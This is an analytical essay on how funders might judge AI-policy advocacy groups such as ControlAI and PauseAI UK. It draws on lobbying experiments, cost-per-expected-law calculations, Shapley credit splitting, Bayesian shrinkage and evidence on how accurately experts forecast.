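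The best argument for ControlAI's influence is that politicians had formed no such coalition anywhere else, and lgonza and the co-author think this clearly makes ControlAI the major contributor. The argument is suggestive, but British politicians may have been unusually receptive, since Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit in 2023 and has Google DeepMind and the AI Security Institute. ControlAI's expansion to other countries offers a better test. In Canada, one ControlAI employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. If coalitions keep appearing soon after ControlAI arrives, and rarely appear where it hasn't, coincidence will be a much less plausible explanation.

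### When researchers chose at random whom to lobby

Some campaigners have let researchers decide at random which legislators they contact. In an experiment published in 2009, the political scientist Daniel Bergan randomly chose which New Hampshire state legislators would get emails from supporters of groups that wanted smoke-free workplaces. Legislators who got the emails were about 20 percentage points more likely to vote for the groups' position.

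Such a large effect from a few emails is probably an overestimate. Even if all 400 members of New Hampshire's lower house had been in the experiment, half in each group, and had split evenly on the bill, the standard error would have been 5 points. The study could then have reliably detected only an effect of 14 points or more. Like the small polls discussed earlier, a study this small can produce a significant result only when its estimate is large.

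Bergan and a colleague later ran a similar experiment in Michigan, where constituents contacted randomly chosen legislators about a school anti-bullying bill. The estimated increase in support was about 12 percentage points. Michigan has only 148 legislators, so on an evenly divided bill, a simple comparison between two equal groups would have a standard error of about 8 points. Researchers can reduce this error by adjusting for party and past votes, but the true effect could still be much smaller than 12 points.

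Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer ran four field experiments on lobbying in two American state legislatures and found no effect. These results should lower a funder's expectations, but they don't show that lobbying never works. An average American state has about 150 legislators. If an experiment lobbied half of them on a bill that divided them evenly, it could reliably detect only an effect of 23 percentage points or more. Four such experiments combined could detect an effect of about 11 points. A lobbyist who won over one legislator in 20 would be very valuable in a close vote, but the effect would almost certainly go undetected in a study of that size.

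The results could differ by chance, but other explanations are plausible. Bergan tested messages from voters, and legislators have more reason to fear voters than professional advocates. New Hampshire's legislators also each represent only about 3,400 residents, are paid $100 a year and have almost no staff, so a handful of emails from constituents may be the most they hear about a bill. A British MP represents over 70,000 voters and has assistants who answer the post. Lobbying may also matter less on bills where party leaders have already told members how to vote, or where other groups are lobbying everyone in the control group.

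ControlAI's briefings differ from all of these because many of the politicians had never thought about superintelligence. Giving someone a first opinion is probably easier than changing an existing one, but no published experiment seems to have tested this with briefings on AI.

Getting a meeting can be much of the problem. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with an American campaign group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when the group said the attendees were donors as when it described them only as constituents. A small group with no donors should therefore expect a lower success rate in Washington than ControlAI has had in London.

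### How often lobbying works

Research on lobbying may not give funders a usable base rate. Animal Ask's *The challenges with measuring the impact of lobbying* reviews that research for groups choosing between animal welfare campaigns, and advises them not to use the estimates in it. Most of the studies report how often lobbied policies succeed, which includes successes that would have happened without any lobbying.

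The reviewers found only one study that isolated the effect of lobbying, and it covered one issue in one setting. They also found the overall success rates unreliable, partly because their own systematic review produced a strange pattern. They suggest using expert judgement or panels of skilled forecasters instead, though forecasters would also struggle with the very small probabilities involved in banning superintelligence.

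Past success rates are still a useful check on optimism. For a book published in 2009, Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues that groups lobbied on in Washington. About 60 per cent of the campaigns failed to change policy. Differences in resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure, which is encouraging for small groups facing rich companies. But a 40 per cent chance of success is far too high a starting estimate for Sobel's bill, because many of the American issues involved modest changes with powerful supporters, while his bill proposes a ban that the government opposes.

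The economist Karam Kang estimated that lobbying had a very small effect on whether American energy policies became law, but that spending on it returned over 130 per cent on average because the policies were worth so much to the companies that lobbied. A funder who puts a high value on an AI law can make the same argument, but has only one bill to judge from, whereas Kang had data on hundreds of energy proposals.

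### Randomising the order of approach

A small group that can't brief everyone at once could learn what its briefings achieve by choosing at random whom to approach first. Suppose it has a list of 200 lawmakers and enough staff to approach 100 in six months. It draws 100 names, approaches them, and leaves the rest until the six months are over. Until then, the second hundred show what the first would have done without the briefings. Dramatic news, such as another break-in by AI agents, should affect both halves of the list about equally.

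The group should first set aside any lawmaker whose timing it can't leave to chance, such as the minister responsible or the chair of a committee about to report. It then pairs the others by party, chamber and past interest in AI, and tosses a coin to decide which lawmaker in each pair to contact first.

Lawmakers can't sign a statement they have never seen, so if only the first hundred receive it, the study will show only that people sign more often when asked. The group should email the statement to all 200 on the same day and offer a briefing only to the first hundred. The difference in signatures between the two groups then measures what the briefings add to the email.

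Speeches and questions are better evidence of a change in behaviour, since they can be observed without asking lawmakers to fill in a form. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains a typical example, a written question about how the government monitors progress towards superintelligence. Parallel Parliament (2026) contains another, the oral question that Baroness Berger put to the government in February 2026. Someone who doesn't know which lawmakers were in which group should search the official record and note whether each lawmaker raised the subject.

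The table gives the smallest effects such a study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting, using the earlier power formula. It assumes that, without a briefing, 2 per cent of lawmakers would sign in the six months and 5 per cent would raise superintelligence in Parliament, but both rates are guesses.

| Lawmakers in each group | Signatures must rise from 2% to | Speakers must rise from 5% to |
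| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 18% | 24% |
| 100 | 12% | 17% |
| 200 | 8% | 13% |
| 300 | 7% | 11% |

These rates apply to everyone the group approaches, including those who never reply. Comparing only the lawmakers who came to a meeting with the whole second group would bring back the original problem, because the most interested lawmakers are the ones who come. If a quarter of the first hundred accept a meeting, and each meeting raises the chance of signing by 48 points, the share of that hundred who sign will rise by 12 points, and the study will probably detect it. But ControlAI says it contacted all British lawmakers, and it held about 160 meetings, which suggests that only about one in ten accepted. At that rate the share would rise by about 5 points, and the study would need 300 lawmakers on each side to detect it.

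Effects on speeches are even harder to detect. With 100 lawmakers in each group and a quarter accepting a meeting, the meeting would have to make a lawmaker an implausible 48 percentage points more likely to speak for the study to detect the effect. A small advocacy organization should expect its first study to show something about signatures and very little about speeches. It could pool its results with those of organizations in other countries that use the same rules. ControlAI is well placed to do this because it plans to expand to every G7 country, and it has only one employee each in Canada and Germany, who can't approach every lawmaker at once.

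Lawmakers also talk to each other. In two experiments in an American state legislature, Adam Zelizer found evidence that legislators take positions from colleagues. Suppose briefings raise the share of briefed lawmakers who sign a statement from 2 to 12 per cent, and conversations with those lawmakers raise the share among unbriefed colleagues from 2 to 4 per cent. Comparing the two groups would give an effect of 8 points, although the briefings added 10 points in the first group and 2 in the second. Asking new signers in the unbriefed group where they heard about the statement would give some idea of how often this happens.

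Waiting does little harm if the campaign's staff would have been busy for six months anyway, but it could do a lot if an important vote is coming, because the campaign would be ignoring lawmakers it could have persuaded. In that case it should shorten the wait so that it ends before the vote, and accept that fewer speeches and signatures will have had time to appear.

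## How can a funder combine the evidence into one estimate?

A funder can put a number on each step between a grant and its result, then multiply the numbers. Suppose a protest group wants £200,000 for a two-year campaign for a British law to pause AI development. That is £100,000 a year, the same as the budget in *One year of PauseAI UK*.

### Two guesses and a division

The funder thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a pause bill comes to a close vote within the two years. If it does, the funder expects the group's work to raise its chance of passing by 0.2 percentage points. The group's effect on the chance of a law is therefore:

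0.05 × 0.002 = 0.0001, or one in ten thousand

Dividing £200,000 by 0.0001 gives a cost of £2 billion per expected law.

Forecasters could help estimate the chance of a close vote. The 0.2 points is harder to estimate, because the best protest studies measured votes per protester, not what MPs did, but it can be converted into a chance of changing one MP's vote. Suppose a close vote is one that the bill wins or loses by 50 votes or fewer, with every margin in that range equally likely. Moving one MP from against to in favour changes the margin by two, which would reverse the result about one time in 50. A rise of 0.2 points therefore equals a one in ten chance of moving one MP. That seems achievable for a competent group, though much less so if party leaders have told MPs how to vote.

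The group might also make MPs less willing to support the bill. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that it lowers the bill's probability of passing by 0.1 points instead of raising it by 0.2. The average effect falls to 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.11 points, and the cost rises to about £3.6 billion per expected law.

### What the law would have to be worth

The grant is worth making only if the funder values the law at more than £3.6 billion, or £2 billion if it sees no risk of backfire. If the funder values the law at £1 billion, each pound spent would return about 28p, or 50p without the risk of backfire.

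For someone who thinks AI could kill everyone, £3.6 billion is a low bar. If preventing one death is worth £2 million, roughly the figure the British government uses to assess road safety schemes, saving all 69 million people in Britain is worth £138 trillion. The law would then need to reduce the chance of extinction by only about one in 38,000.

But a pause also delays whatever good AI would do. If that delay cost Britain £30 billion, about 1 per cent of a year's national income, the law would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about one in 4,000 to make up for it. A British law might do little about systems built in California. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* adds that a weak law could lead to stronger ones or make politicians feel they had done enough. The group isn't worth funding if the funder thinks the law would do more harm than good.

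### Laws that would have passed anyway

Suppose the funder values the law at £50 billion, or £1 billion a year for 50 years. If we ignore the risk of backfire, the group's one-in-ten-thousand chance is worth £5 million, or £25 for each pound spent.

That figure assumes the law would otherwise never pass. Most advocacy campaigns only bring a change forward, according to *Our approach to charity*, Founders Pledge's guide to how it chooses charities for entrepreneurs to support. If the group brings the law forward by two years, the gain is £2 billion instead of £50 billion, and the return falls from £25 to £1. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the law would otherwise never pass and a 90 per cent chance that it would pass two years later, the average gain is £6.8 billion and the return is £3.40.

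Evaluators often assume a gain of about five years, which may be too short for laws that pass or fail narrowly. Research on American state referendums since 1900 found that just under 80 per cent of policies that barely passed were in force a century later, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that barely failed. Many of the losing policies were never revived. AI policy may be different, because one disaster could bring the subject back to Parliament within a week.

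The estimate also depends on when the benefits come. If the whole £50 billion comes in the first five years, while the most dangerous systems are being built, a two-year gain is worth £20 billion.

### Money that would have come anyway

The funder's grant may replace someone else's. *Giving Multipliers* (Flynn-Do, 2022) gives the example of a charity that can use $100 and a rich donor who will pay whatever others don't. If someone else gives the charity $50, it still gets $100 in total, and the rich donor has $50 more to spend elsewhere. The gift's effect depends entirely on what the rich donor does with that $50.

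Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that another donor would have funded the protest group, and that this donor's next choice returns £1 per pound. The funder's grant is then worth 0.6 × £25 + 0.4 × £1 = £15.40 per pound. A grant can also attract money from others, since some donors won't cover an organisation's whole budget and will wait for others to contribute.

In June 2026, it was hard to judge whether PauseAI UK would survive without a new donor's gift. Its parent organisation had paid all its costs until the end of that month, and by 11 June the group had raised only about £5,000 to replace that money. A donor might therefore reasonably have concluded that nobody else would save it. PauseAI held another London rally in November, so either money arrived or volunteers carried on without it. Counting everything the group did after June as the effect of a June gift could overstate what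 the gift achieved.

The next £200,000 may also achieve less than the first. If the group's effect grows with the square root of its budget, doubling the budget raises the effect from 0.2 to 0.283 points. The extra 0.083 points cost £4.8 billion per expected law, compared with an average of £2.8 billion over both grants. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) suggests a cruder rule for whole fields, that cost-effectiveness may be inversely proportional to the money already invested. Dickens describes policy advocacy and communication as neglected in *AI safety landscape and strategic gaps*, so advocacy could be a good buy by that rule. The rule fails for a grant that saves a group from closing.

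### When two groups both claim the credit

PauseAI and Pull the Plug each brought about 150 people to the London march in February 2026. Suppose newspapers would have ignored a march of fewer than 200. If either group had stayed away, there would have been no coverage, so each can truthfully claim all of it, and their claims add up to 200 per cent. If each group had brought 250 people, neither would have been necessary, and their counterfactual credit would add up to zero.

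Shapley values divide the credit among groups so that the shares always add up to 100 per cent. Each group's share is what it adds when it joins the march, averaged over every possible order of arrival. If the two groups bring 150 people each, the first to arrive adds no coverage and the second adds all of it. Each group comes second in half of the orders, so each gets half the credit. If they bring 250 people each, the first to arrive adds all the coverage, and each group again gets half the credit.

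A funding decision should still rest on counterfactual credit. Suppose the coverage is worth £10,000 and requires both groups, and PauseAI needs £6,000 to bring its 150 people. If Pull the Plug is certain to come, funding PauseAI gains the full £10,000. But PauseAI's Shapley value is only £5,000, so a funder who relied on it would wrongly reject the grant. If either group would be enough, the Shapley value is still £5,000, and a funder who relied on it could pay £4,000 to bring the second group and gain nothing.

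Counterfactual credit can mislead donors who don't talk to each other. If each pays £6,000 assuming the other group will come, together they spend £12,000 on coverage worth £10,000. They should compare the total cost with the total benefit before either commits. A donor who can't find out the other's plans should multiply the £10,000 by the chance that the other group will come, and pay the £6,000 only if that chance is above 60 per cent.

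Shapley values are better suited to splitting a shared bill, or to checking that a funder's grantees haven't counted the same victory more than once. They also require more knowledge than evaluators usually have, because calculating them for ten groups means estimating what each of 1,024 combinations of groups would have achieved.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

The funder isn't sure of the 5 per cent or the 0.2 points. Suppose its 90 per cent confidence ranges are 1 to 25 per cent for the chance of a close vote and 0.02 to 2 points for the group's effect. If both follow lognormal distributions, in which an estimate is as likely to be five times too high as five times too low, the group's median effect on the chance of a law is still one in ten thousand. But the average effect is 4.3 in ten thousand, which reduces the cost per expected law from £2 billion to about £465 million.

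The average is higher because the funder can underestimate the group by much more than they can overestimate it. A group ten times as effective as the funder thought adds an extra 1.8 points, while one a tenth as effective adds only 0.18 fewer. The best tenth of the possibilities account for two-thirds of the average, and the best hundredth for more than a quarter. The group has only about a 20 per cent chance of being at least as good as the average.

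The funder can't ignore those unlikely high values, but it also knows the least about them. If it widens the range for the group's effect to between 0.008 and 5 points, the middle value stays at 0.2, but the group looks two and a half times as good. A funder should be suspicious of that increase, because it comes only from being less certain about the effect.

The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values, with no backfire unless stated.

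| Input | Worst value | Cost per expected law | Best value | Cost per expected law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group's effect on a close vote | 0.02 points | £20 billion | 2 points | £200 million |
| Chance of a close vote | 1% | £10 billion | 25% | £400 million |
| Chance of backfire | 60% | £20 billion | 0% | £2 billion |
| Cost, with or without unpaid work | £400,000 | £4 billion | £200,000 | £2 billion |

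The group's effect on a close vote matters most, though the chance of backfire can matter more, because the group does harm on average if that chance is above two-thirds. The value of the law has a wider range than either, since reasonable people could put it at £100 million, £100 billion or a negative value.

Research is most useful on the uncertainties that could change a funding decision, which aren't always the largest ones. The climate team at Founders Pledge runs thousands of simulations to find out which uncertainties could change its choice of grants, and directs its research there. A funder who values the law at £50 billion would fund the group whether the chance of a close vote was 1 or 25 per cent, so further work on that estimate would be wasted. If the funder valued the law at £5 billion, the decision could depend on that chance.

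### A published estimate

Few donors to AI politics publish their calculations, but Eric Neyman did in October 2025, in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*. Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill, was running for Congress.

Neyman estimated a 1.6 per cent chance that Bores would lose the Democratic primary by fewer than 1,000 votes, so each extra vote had a 0.0016 per cent chance of deciding it. Raising Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point would therefore take 625 votes, or $187,500 of advertising at $300 per vote. Neyman thought money given on the campaign's first day was worth 2.5 times as much as money given in 2026, because early strength attracts endorsements. He also reduced the estimated benefit by 10 per cent in case the donations provoked opponents to spend more. These adjustments bring the cost of one percentage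 point to about $83,000, which he gave as $85,000.

He then estimated what a win would be worth:

- Wise decisions by the American government, compared with unwise ones, would reduce existential risk by 5 percentage points.
- Congress accounts for 10 per cent of those decisions.
- Bores would make Congress 2 per cent better on AI.
- Doubling the result allows for higher offices he might hold later.

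Multiplying these gives a reduction of one in 5,000 if Bores wins. So $85,000 buys a reduction of one in 500,000.

The hypothetical protest group compares poorly. At $1.30 to the pound, it would match Neyman's figure only if a British pause law reduced existential risk by about 6 percentage points, or about 11 after accounting for the risk of backfire. Even 6 points is more than Neyman expects from wise decisions by the entire American government.

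Dickens (2025) rebuilt the first half of the model with ranges in *Epistemic Spot Check*. Neyman had been 50 per cent confident that a one-point rise cost between $40,000 and $170,000. Dickens's range was $36,000 to $380,000. The cost of a vote mattered most, and Dickens thought another five to ten hours of reading could narrow that estimate. He called the two adjustments, for early money and for provoked opponents, "completely made up". He didn't attempt the second half of the model, where the numbers are much harder to check.

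In 2026 Neyman's *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* estimated that $3,500 would buy about five votes and raise Bores's chances of winning by a little over 0.01 percentage points. The earlier October figures implied about 0.04 points. The race had become closer, which made each vote more valuable, but votes now cost $700 each and donors no longer had the advantage of giving early.

Bores lost in June. With 85 per cent of the votes counted, he had 35 per cent to Micah Lasher's 39, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). If turnout was about 90,000, as in other recent primaries there, he lost by roughly 3,600 votes, and one more donation would not have changed the result. The result is weak evidence about whether the model was right, because Neyman had given Bores only a 20 per cent chance of winning at the start.

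### Shrinking an impressive estimate

Neyman also wrote that donations to Bores were about 25 times as good as donations to standard AI safety charities. The protest group's estimated return of £25 per pound, for a law worth £50 billion, is equally impressive. An estimate that high is more likely than an ordinary one to contain a large error in the group's favour, so the funder should lower it towards the return expected from a typical campaign.

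Suppose the funder thinks a typical campaign returns £1 per pound, and that 90 per cent of campaigns return between 10p and £10. This is its prior. How far it should trust the new estimate depends on how widely real campaigns vary and how large the estimate's error might be:

Weight on the estimate = variance of the prior ÷ (variance of the prior + variance of the estimate's error)

The variances are on a logarithmic scale, so doubling counts as much as halving. The prior's variance is 1.96, and the error's variance is 2.92, based on the two ranges in the last calculation. The weight is therefore 1.96 ÷ (1.96 + 2.92) = 0.40, and the revised middle estimate is 25 to the power of 0.40, or about £3.60.

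The prior has an even larger effect on the average return, lowering it from £107 per pound, a figure inflated by those unlikely high values, to about £6.50. The group still looks better than a campaign the funder knows nothing about, which would average £2.70.

Better evidence would justify less shrinkage. If the estimate were probably within a factor of three of the truth, the middle figure would fall only from £25 to £14. If the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, the middle figure would fall to £1.90. The result also depends on the prior, so a funder who thinks a typical campaign returns 10p would end up with a middle estimate of about 90p.

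In its climate work, Founders Pledge is similarly sceptical of claims to have found the most effective charity in a crowded field. Its standard response is that "false positive is by far the likeliest explanation here".

### Comparing instead of pricing

Comparing two groups can be easier than estimating the value of either. Suppose one group would add 0.2 percentage points to a bill's chance of passing for £200,000, and another would add 0.3 percentage points for £600,000. The first is twice as good value. A funder can conclude this without estimating the law's worth or the chance of a close vote, because these are the same for both groups.

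Founders Pledge's *How we use Elo ratings to evaluate long-term funding opportunities* describes a switch from scoring grants to comparing charities in pairs. Its researchers used to score grants in "Petrov points", each equal to a hundred-millionth of a per cent improvement in the value of the whole future per million dollars, but found the scores slow to produce, subjective and hard to explain. They now pick a winner from each pair, give their reasons, and update the ratings much as chess federations do. A charity starts at 1,000 points and can gain or lose up to 32 in one comparison.

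This method still relies on invented numbers. Founders Pledge treats a gap of 200 points as a tenfold difference in effectiveness. In chess, a player with a 200-point advantage scores about 76 per cent of the available points, so a charity that wins roughly three comparisons in four counts as ten times as good. The comparisons show which charity the researchers prefer, but the tenfold figure is an assumption. The comparisons also can't show whether even the best charity is worth its cost.

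### Are invented numbers better than none?

Critics of these models say that multiplying guesses makes them look more reliable than they are. The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) calls its assumptions "first-pass guesses". It estimated the value of a $5,200 social event at a research conference in years of useful research per million dollars. An early version of the calculation gave 34,000. Adjusting for the seniority of the guests and the relevance of their work raised this to 394,000, and allowing for productivity, career changes and the passage of time cut it to 29,000. Even at 29,000, the event came out about 170 times as cost-effective as paying a scientist for a year.

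A precise estimate can also have the wrong sign. Founders Pledge once estimated that a climate group's work on a US tax credit for carbon capture prevented emissions at $0.11 a ton. A critic in the discussion of *Climate recommendations in EA* argued that the group's support for the credit probably increased emissions.

Defenders of the models reply that a funder who refuses to write down numbers still acts on them. If it values a law at £10 billion and gives the protest group £200,000, it is acting as if the group adds at least one in 50,000 to the law's chances. If it turns the group down, it is acting as if the group adds less than that, or as if the money would do more good elsewhere. Describing the chances in words only makes these assumptions harder to see. Founders Pledge cites research in which people took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20 to 80 per cent.

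The reply is correct, but it justifies only rough numbers. The funder can decide that the group clears one in 50,000 without knowing whether the true figure is one in 10,000 or one in 20,000. Flynn-Do thinks estimates of how much money fundraising groups raise could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, so publishes only broad categories. Estimates for protest groups are much less certain.

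Rough numbers stop being useful when the stakes are enormous. If saving everyone in Britain is worth £138 trillion, a one in a billion chance of it is worth £138,000, and no evidence could distinguish that chance from zero. The calculation then mostly reflects how much the funder already wanted to pay. Founders Pledge warns that such large values make it easy to justify almost any grant.

Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt go further in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, arguing that the causes of political change are so tangled that evaluating a single project, rather than a whole organisation or field, is almost impossible. *Assessing Advocacy*, in the same journal, responds that foundations can make progress by checking each project against a list of factors crucial to success. For a campaign to protect 2.5 million acres of public land, the main question was whether it could get regulators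 to act quickly enough. A funder could ask the same question about the protest group before multiplying any numbers. If no pause bill can reach a vote within two years, the chance of a close vote is zero, and so is the whole estimate.

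## How should funders and organisers decide when estimates are this uncertain?

Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt would advise the funder to find out how good the organisers are, fund several groups, and judge them all together years later, rather than score the protest group's two-year campaign. Their influential 2011 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review defends the view that only experienced people can judge advocacy.

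### The case for trained judgement

Teles and Schmitt start from the premise that politics is unpredictable. Campaigners for American health care reform and for a limit on carbon emissions both worked for more than a decade, spent heavily and sought allies in business. In 2010 health care reform became law, while the climate bill never reached the floor of the Senate. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly luck, in which case an evaluator would learn very little from comparing the two campaigns' methods.

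Intermediate outcomes can mislead too. A modest law may convince politicians that they have dealt with a problem, and an early victory may alert opponents. Tactics also lose their effect with overuse. Flooding Congress with phone calls once showed that many voters cared, but it became nearly useless when every group did it.

Teles and Schmitt call advocacy evaluation a craft and compare the evaluator to a foreign intelligence analyst, who builds a picture from patchy statistics, biased sources and even known lies. An evaluator who knows a political field well can tell whether an organisation spots opportunities, changes tactics when the old ones fail, and has policymakers' respect. Funders should judge organisations on those qualities, spread their money across many of them, and tolerate a lot of failures.

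The two men later looked back on the article in Firetail's *A shield not a sword*. Teles said he had meant it as something campaigners could use against funders who demanded proof in advance. He compared political change to a revolver with 20,000 chambers that spins every day. Advocates can only make sure they have a bullet ready. If one chamber is loaded, an excellent organisation that is ready every day for ten years has about a 17 per cent chance of seeing it fire, so its funder would see no victory about five times out of six.

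Teles added that he was not "a complete measurement nihilist". He wants organisations to measure whatever helps them improve, but worries that the exercise turns into an audit once a donor looks at the figures.

### What evaluators and effective altruists want

Within weeks, professional evaluators replied to the article, also in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. David Devlin-Foltz of the Aspen Institute agreed that evaluators can rarely establish exactly who caused a change. But his team helps clients write down how they expect change to happen, and later checks which assumptions were wrong. Lisa Ranghelli of the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy said her organisation already studied sets of advocacy groups over five years and checked their claims with policymakers and the press.

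Teles and Schmitt pointed out that one popular planning guide offered 43 activities and outcomes to choose from. An evaluator who picks from such a list is relying on judgement, even if the result is called a model. Writing the choice down still helps. If a group says that 100 signatures will lead to a government consultation, and gets the signatures but no consultation, everyone can see which assumption failed.

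Evaluators also defend interim measures because campaigners can't wait 20 years to learn whether they are on track. Morariu and Brennan's *Effective Advocacy Evaluation* (2009) recommends grants of three to five years, money that groups can move between activities, and report deadlines that avoid the busiest weeks of a campaign. Teles and Schmitt would probably agree with all of that.

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money does the most good, has produced a stronger demand, for figures that strangers can compare and check. The charity evaluator GiveWell looks for giving opportunities it can justify with public, verifiable information. Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to the movement, dropped that requirement. Two of its blog posts on the risks of AI took over 70 hours to write and still gave only an outline of its reasons. In a 2016 essay, Open Philanthropy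 said that it would back work that was more than 90 per cent likely to fail, and that it didn't expect to justify itself fully in writing. So some effective altruists are closer to Teles and Schmitt's view than to GiveWell's.

Publishing figures lets other people correct them, which they can't do with a grant officer's private impression. When Abramovitch and Chen ranked AI safety YouTubers, the creators pointed out large errors in the data.

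Most people in this debate accept that luck matters and that several groups usually share the credit for a win. They disagree about whether anyone can check an expert's judgement, and whether measuring campaigns makes them worse.

### How good is expert judgement?

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, concludes that intuition deserves trust when a field is regular enough to learn and gives quick, clear feedback. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, while Klein had studied the skill of firefighters and nurses. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Fire commanders work under both conditions, but people making long-term political forecasts have neither, and Philip Tetlock found that experts did no better at these forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. An expert's confidence is a poor guide, because people who succeed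 by luck also come to believe they are skilled.

This is a problem for anyone who claims to know which AI campaigns will change the law, since there have been hardly any results to learn from. The comparison with intelligence analysts doesn't seem to help their case either, because Kahneman and Klein cite a review that lists analysts among the professions whose experienced members perform poorly.

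Later evidence is more favourable to the analysts. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that one intelligence unit made over about six years. The forecasts were in the right direction 94 per cent of the time and explained 76 per cent of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20 per cent for the best forecasters in Tetlock's study. Senior analysts did better than junior ones.

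So political experience can be useful. But these forecasts covered no more than about a year, and some may have been easy, such as one that gave two countries a 1 in 10 chance of starting a war within six months. They could be scored because the analysts attached numbers to them, and Mandel and Barnes note that intelligence organisations seldom keep such a record. The study supports trained judgement only when it is expressed as numerical forecasts that can be scored, which Teles and Schmitt, who distrust formal criteria, don't ask for.

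Funders have begun to check the accuracy of their own judgements. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*, acknowledged that Open Philanthropy's grants "rely crucially" on subjective judgements. Its staff had made 2,850 predictions about grants by March 2022, and Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, analysed the 743 they had scored. The average Brier score was 0.217, slightly better than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50 per cent. Prieto's figures imply a score of about 15 per cent on the measure that gave the intelligence analysts 76 per cent.

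When staff put an event's chance above 90 per cent, it happened only slightly more than half the time, but they made just eight such predictions. Staff made most predictions in seconds or minutes, so the result is weak evidence of how good their best judgement is. They also usually scored their own predictions, which probably made them look more accurate than they were.

Experience seems to help least in predicting what will persuade the public. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) compared professionals' guesses with experimental results. The 1,524 practitioners barely beat chance at judging 172 real campaign messages, and the more experienced ones did no better (Yale University, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, 2024). *Politicizing mask-wearing* found that academics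 and practitioners predicted the effects of health messages better than other people did, but every group overestimated them. Organisers should therefore test a slogan even when they are sure it works.

People are also too optimistic about their own projects. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, researchers gave their own medical trials an average 72 per cent chance of finishing on time, but only 13 per cent did. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) found milder over-optimism in 198 forecasts, particularly about timelines.

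A funder should therefore trust experienced people most on things they have seen many times, such as whether an organiser keeps promises or recovers from a bad month. It should trust them much less on whether a law will pass in five years. It should also ask for their predictions in writing and score them, since people in a field can easily mistake reputation for accuracy. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) argues that respected insiders set the standards for intelligence analysis and that their prestige took the place of testing. The same could easily happen in AI safety, a small field where many funders and campaigners know each other.

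### When signatures become the target

There seems to be no study of how much funders' measurements distort campaigns, though it is easy to see how they could. The main evidence is the experience of people such as Teles, who complains about "vanity metrics" like downloads and retweets.

Suppose an adviser has 200 hours to spend on a bill. The adviser can brief 20 sympathetic backbenchers, who will all sign a statement, or try to win over a sceptical minister, with a one in four chance of success. If the minister's support is worth that of 200 backbenchers, lobbying the minister is worth 50 backbenchers on average. But it will probably produce no signature, so an adviser whose funding depends on signatures will brief the backbenchers instead.

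A group can also collect more names by making a weaker demand, so a funder who counted only names would reward a mild statement like ControlAI's over a call for a ban.

Views have the same weakness. When Dickens ranked AI safety channels by views per dollar, short clips came first, so a funder who pays for views will get short clips. A funder who pays for emails to MPs may get more emails from the same enthusiasts, and MPs may start ignoring them, as Congress learned to ignore phone calls.

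If funders drop the numbers, campaigners can still work to impress the person who decides the grant. Teles and Schmitt acknowledge that advocates have strong reasons to exaggerate their importance, and that friends rate each other too generously. In the 2016 essay, Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky wrote that he lived with friends from the effective altruism movement and valued their advice on grants. The organisation disclosed such ties to its decision-makers, but in 2017 it stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the groups it worked with. It had reasons to rely on people it trusted, but outsiders can't tell how much friendship affected a grant.

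A sensible compromise is for funders to let campaigners choose measures for their own use, and to ask them what they learned and what they changed as a result. Funders can then have an outsider check a few randomly chosen claims. They should rely most on evidence that is hard to produce without real progress, such as a government adviser mentioning the campaign's demand unprompted, and should not base any grant on a single count.

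### A portfolio after ten years

The case for spreading money across many risky grants is that one large success can outweigh many failures. *Hits-Based Giving*, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), treats a grant that will certainly prevent 500 deaths as equal to one with a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000. The funder lists its support for campaigns to build more housing and to free hens from cages among its successes. Its failures include advocacy for pandemic preparedness, for which Congress and other bodies never authorised most of the proposed money.

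These examples show that campaign grants can pay off, but not whether the whole portfolio did, because the funder chose the examples. The 2016 essay made a similar case from famous successes, such as the research behind the contraceptive pill, and noted that nobody had counted any accompanying failures.

Even counting the results of every grant can leave a lot of doubt about a funder's skill. Suppose a funder makes 50 grants of £100,000 over ten years, and a win is worth £20 million. A skilled funder picks campaigns with a 2 per cent chance each of causing a win, which on average produces one win and a fourfold return. A mediocre funder picks campaigns with a 0.5 per cent chance and breaks even on average. The skilled funder still has a 36 per cent chance of ending the decade with no wins.

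The table starts from a 50 per cent probability that the funder is skilled, and assumes that the grants succeed or fail independently.

| Wins after 50 grants | Chance if skilled | Chance if mediocre | Probability that the funder is skilled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36% | 78% | 32% |
| One | 37% | 20% | 66% |
| Two | 19% | 2% | 89% |

A single win should only moderately change a funder's opinion of itself. Groups lobbying for the same law tend to win or lose together, so a funder of AI campaigns would need to support campaigns with different demands, targets and countries to spread its risk.

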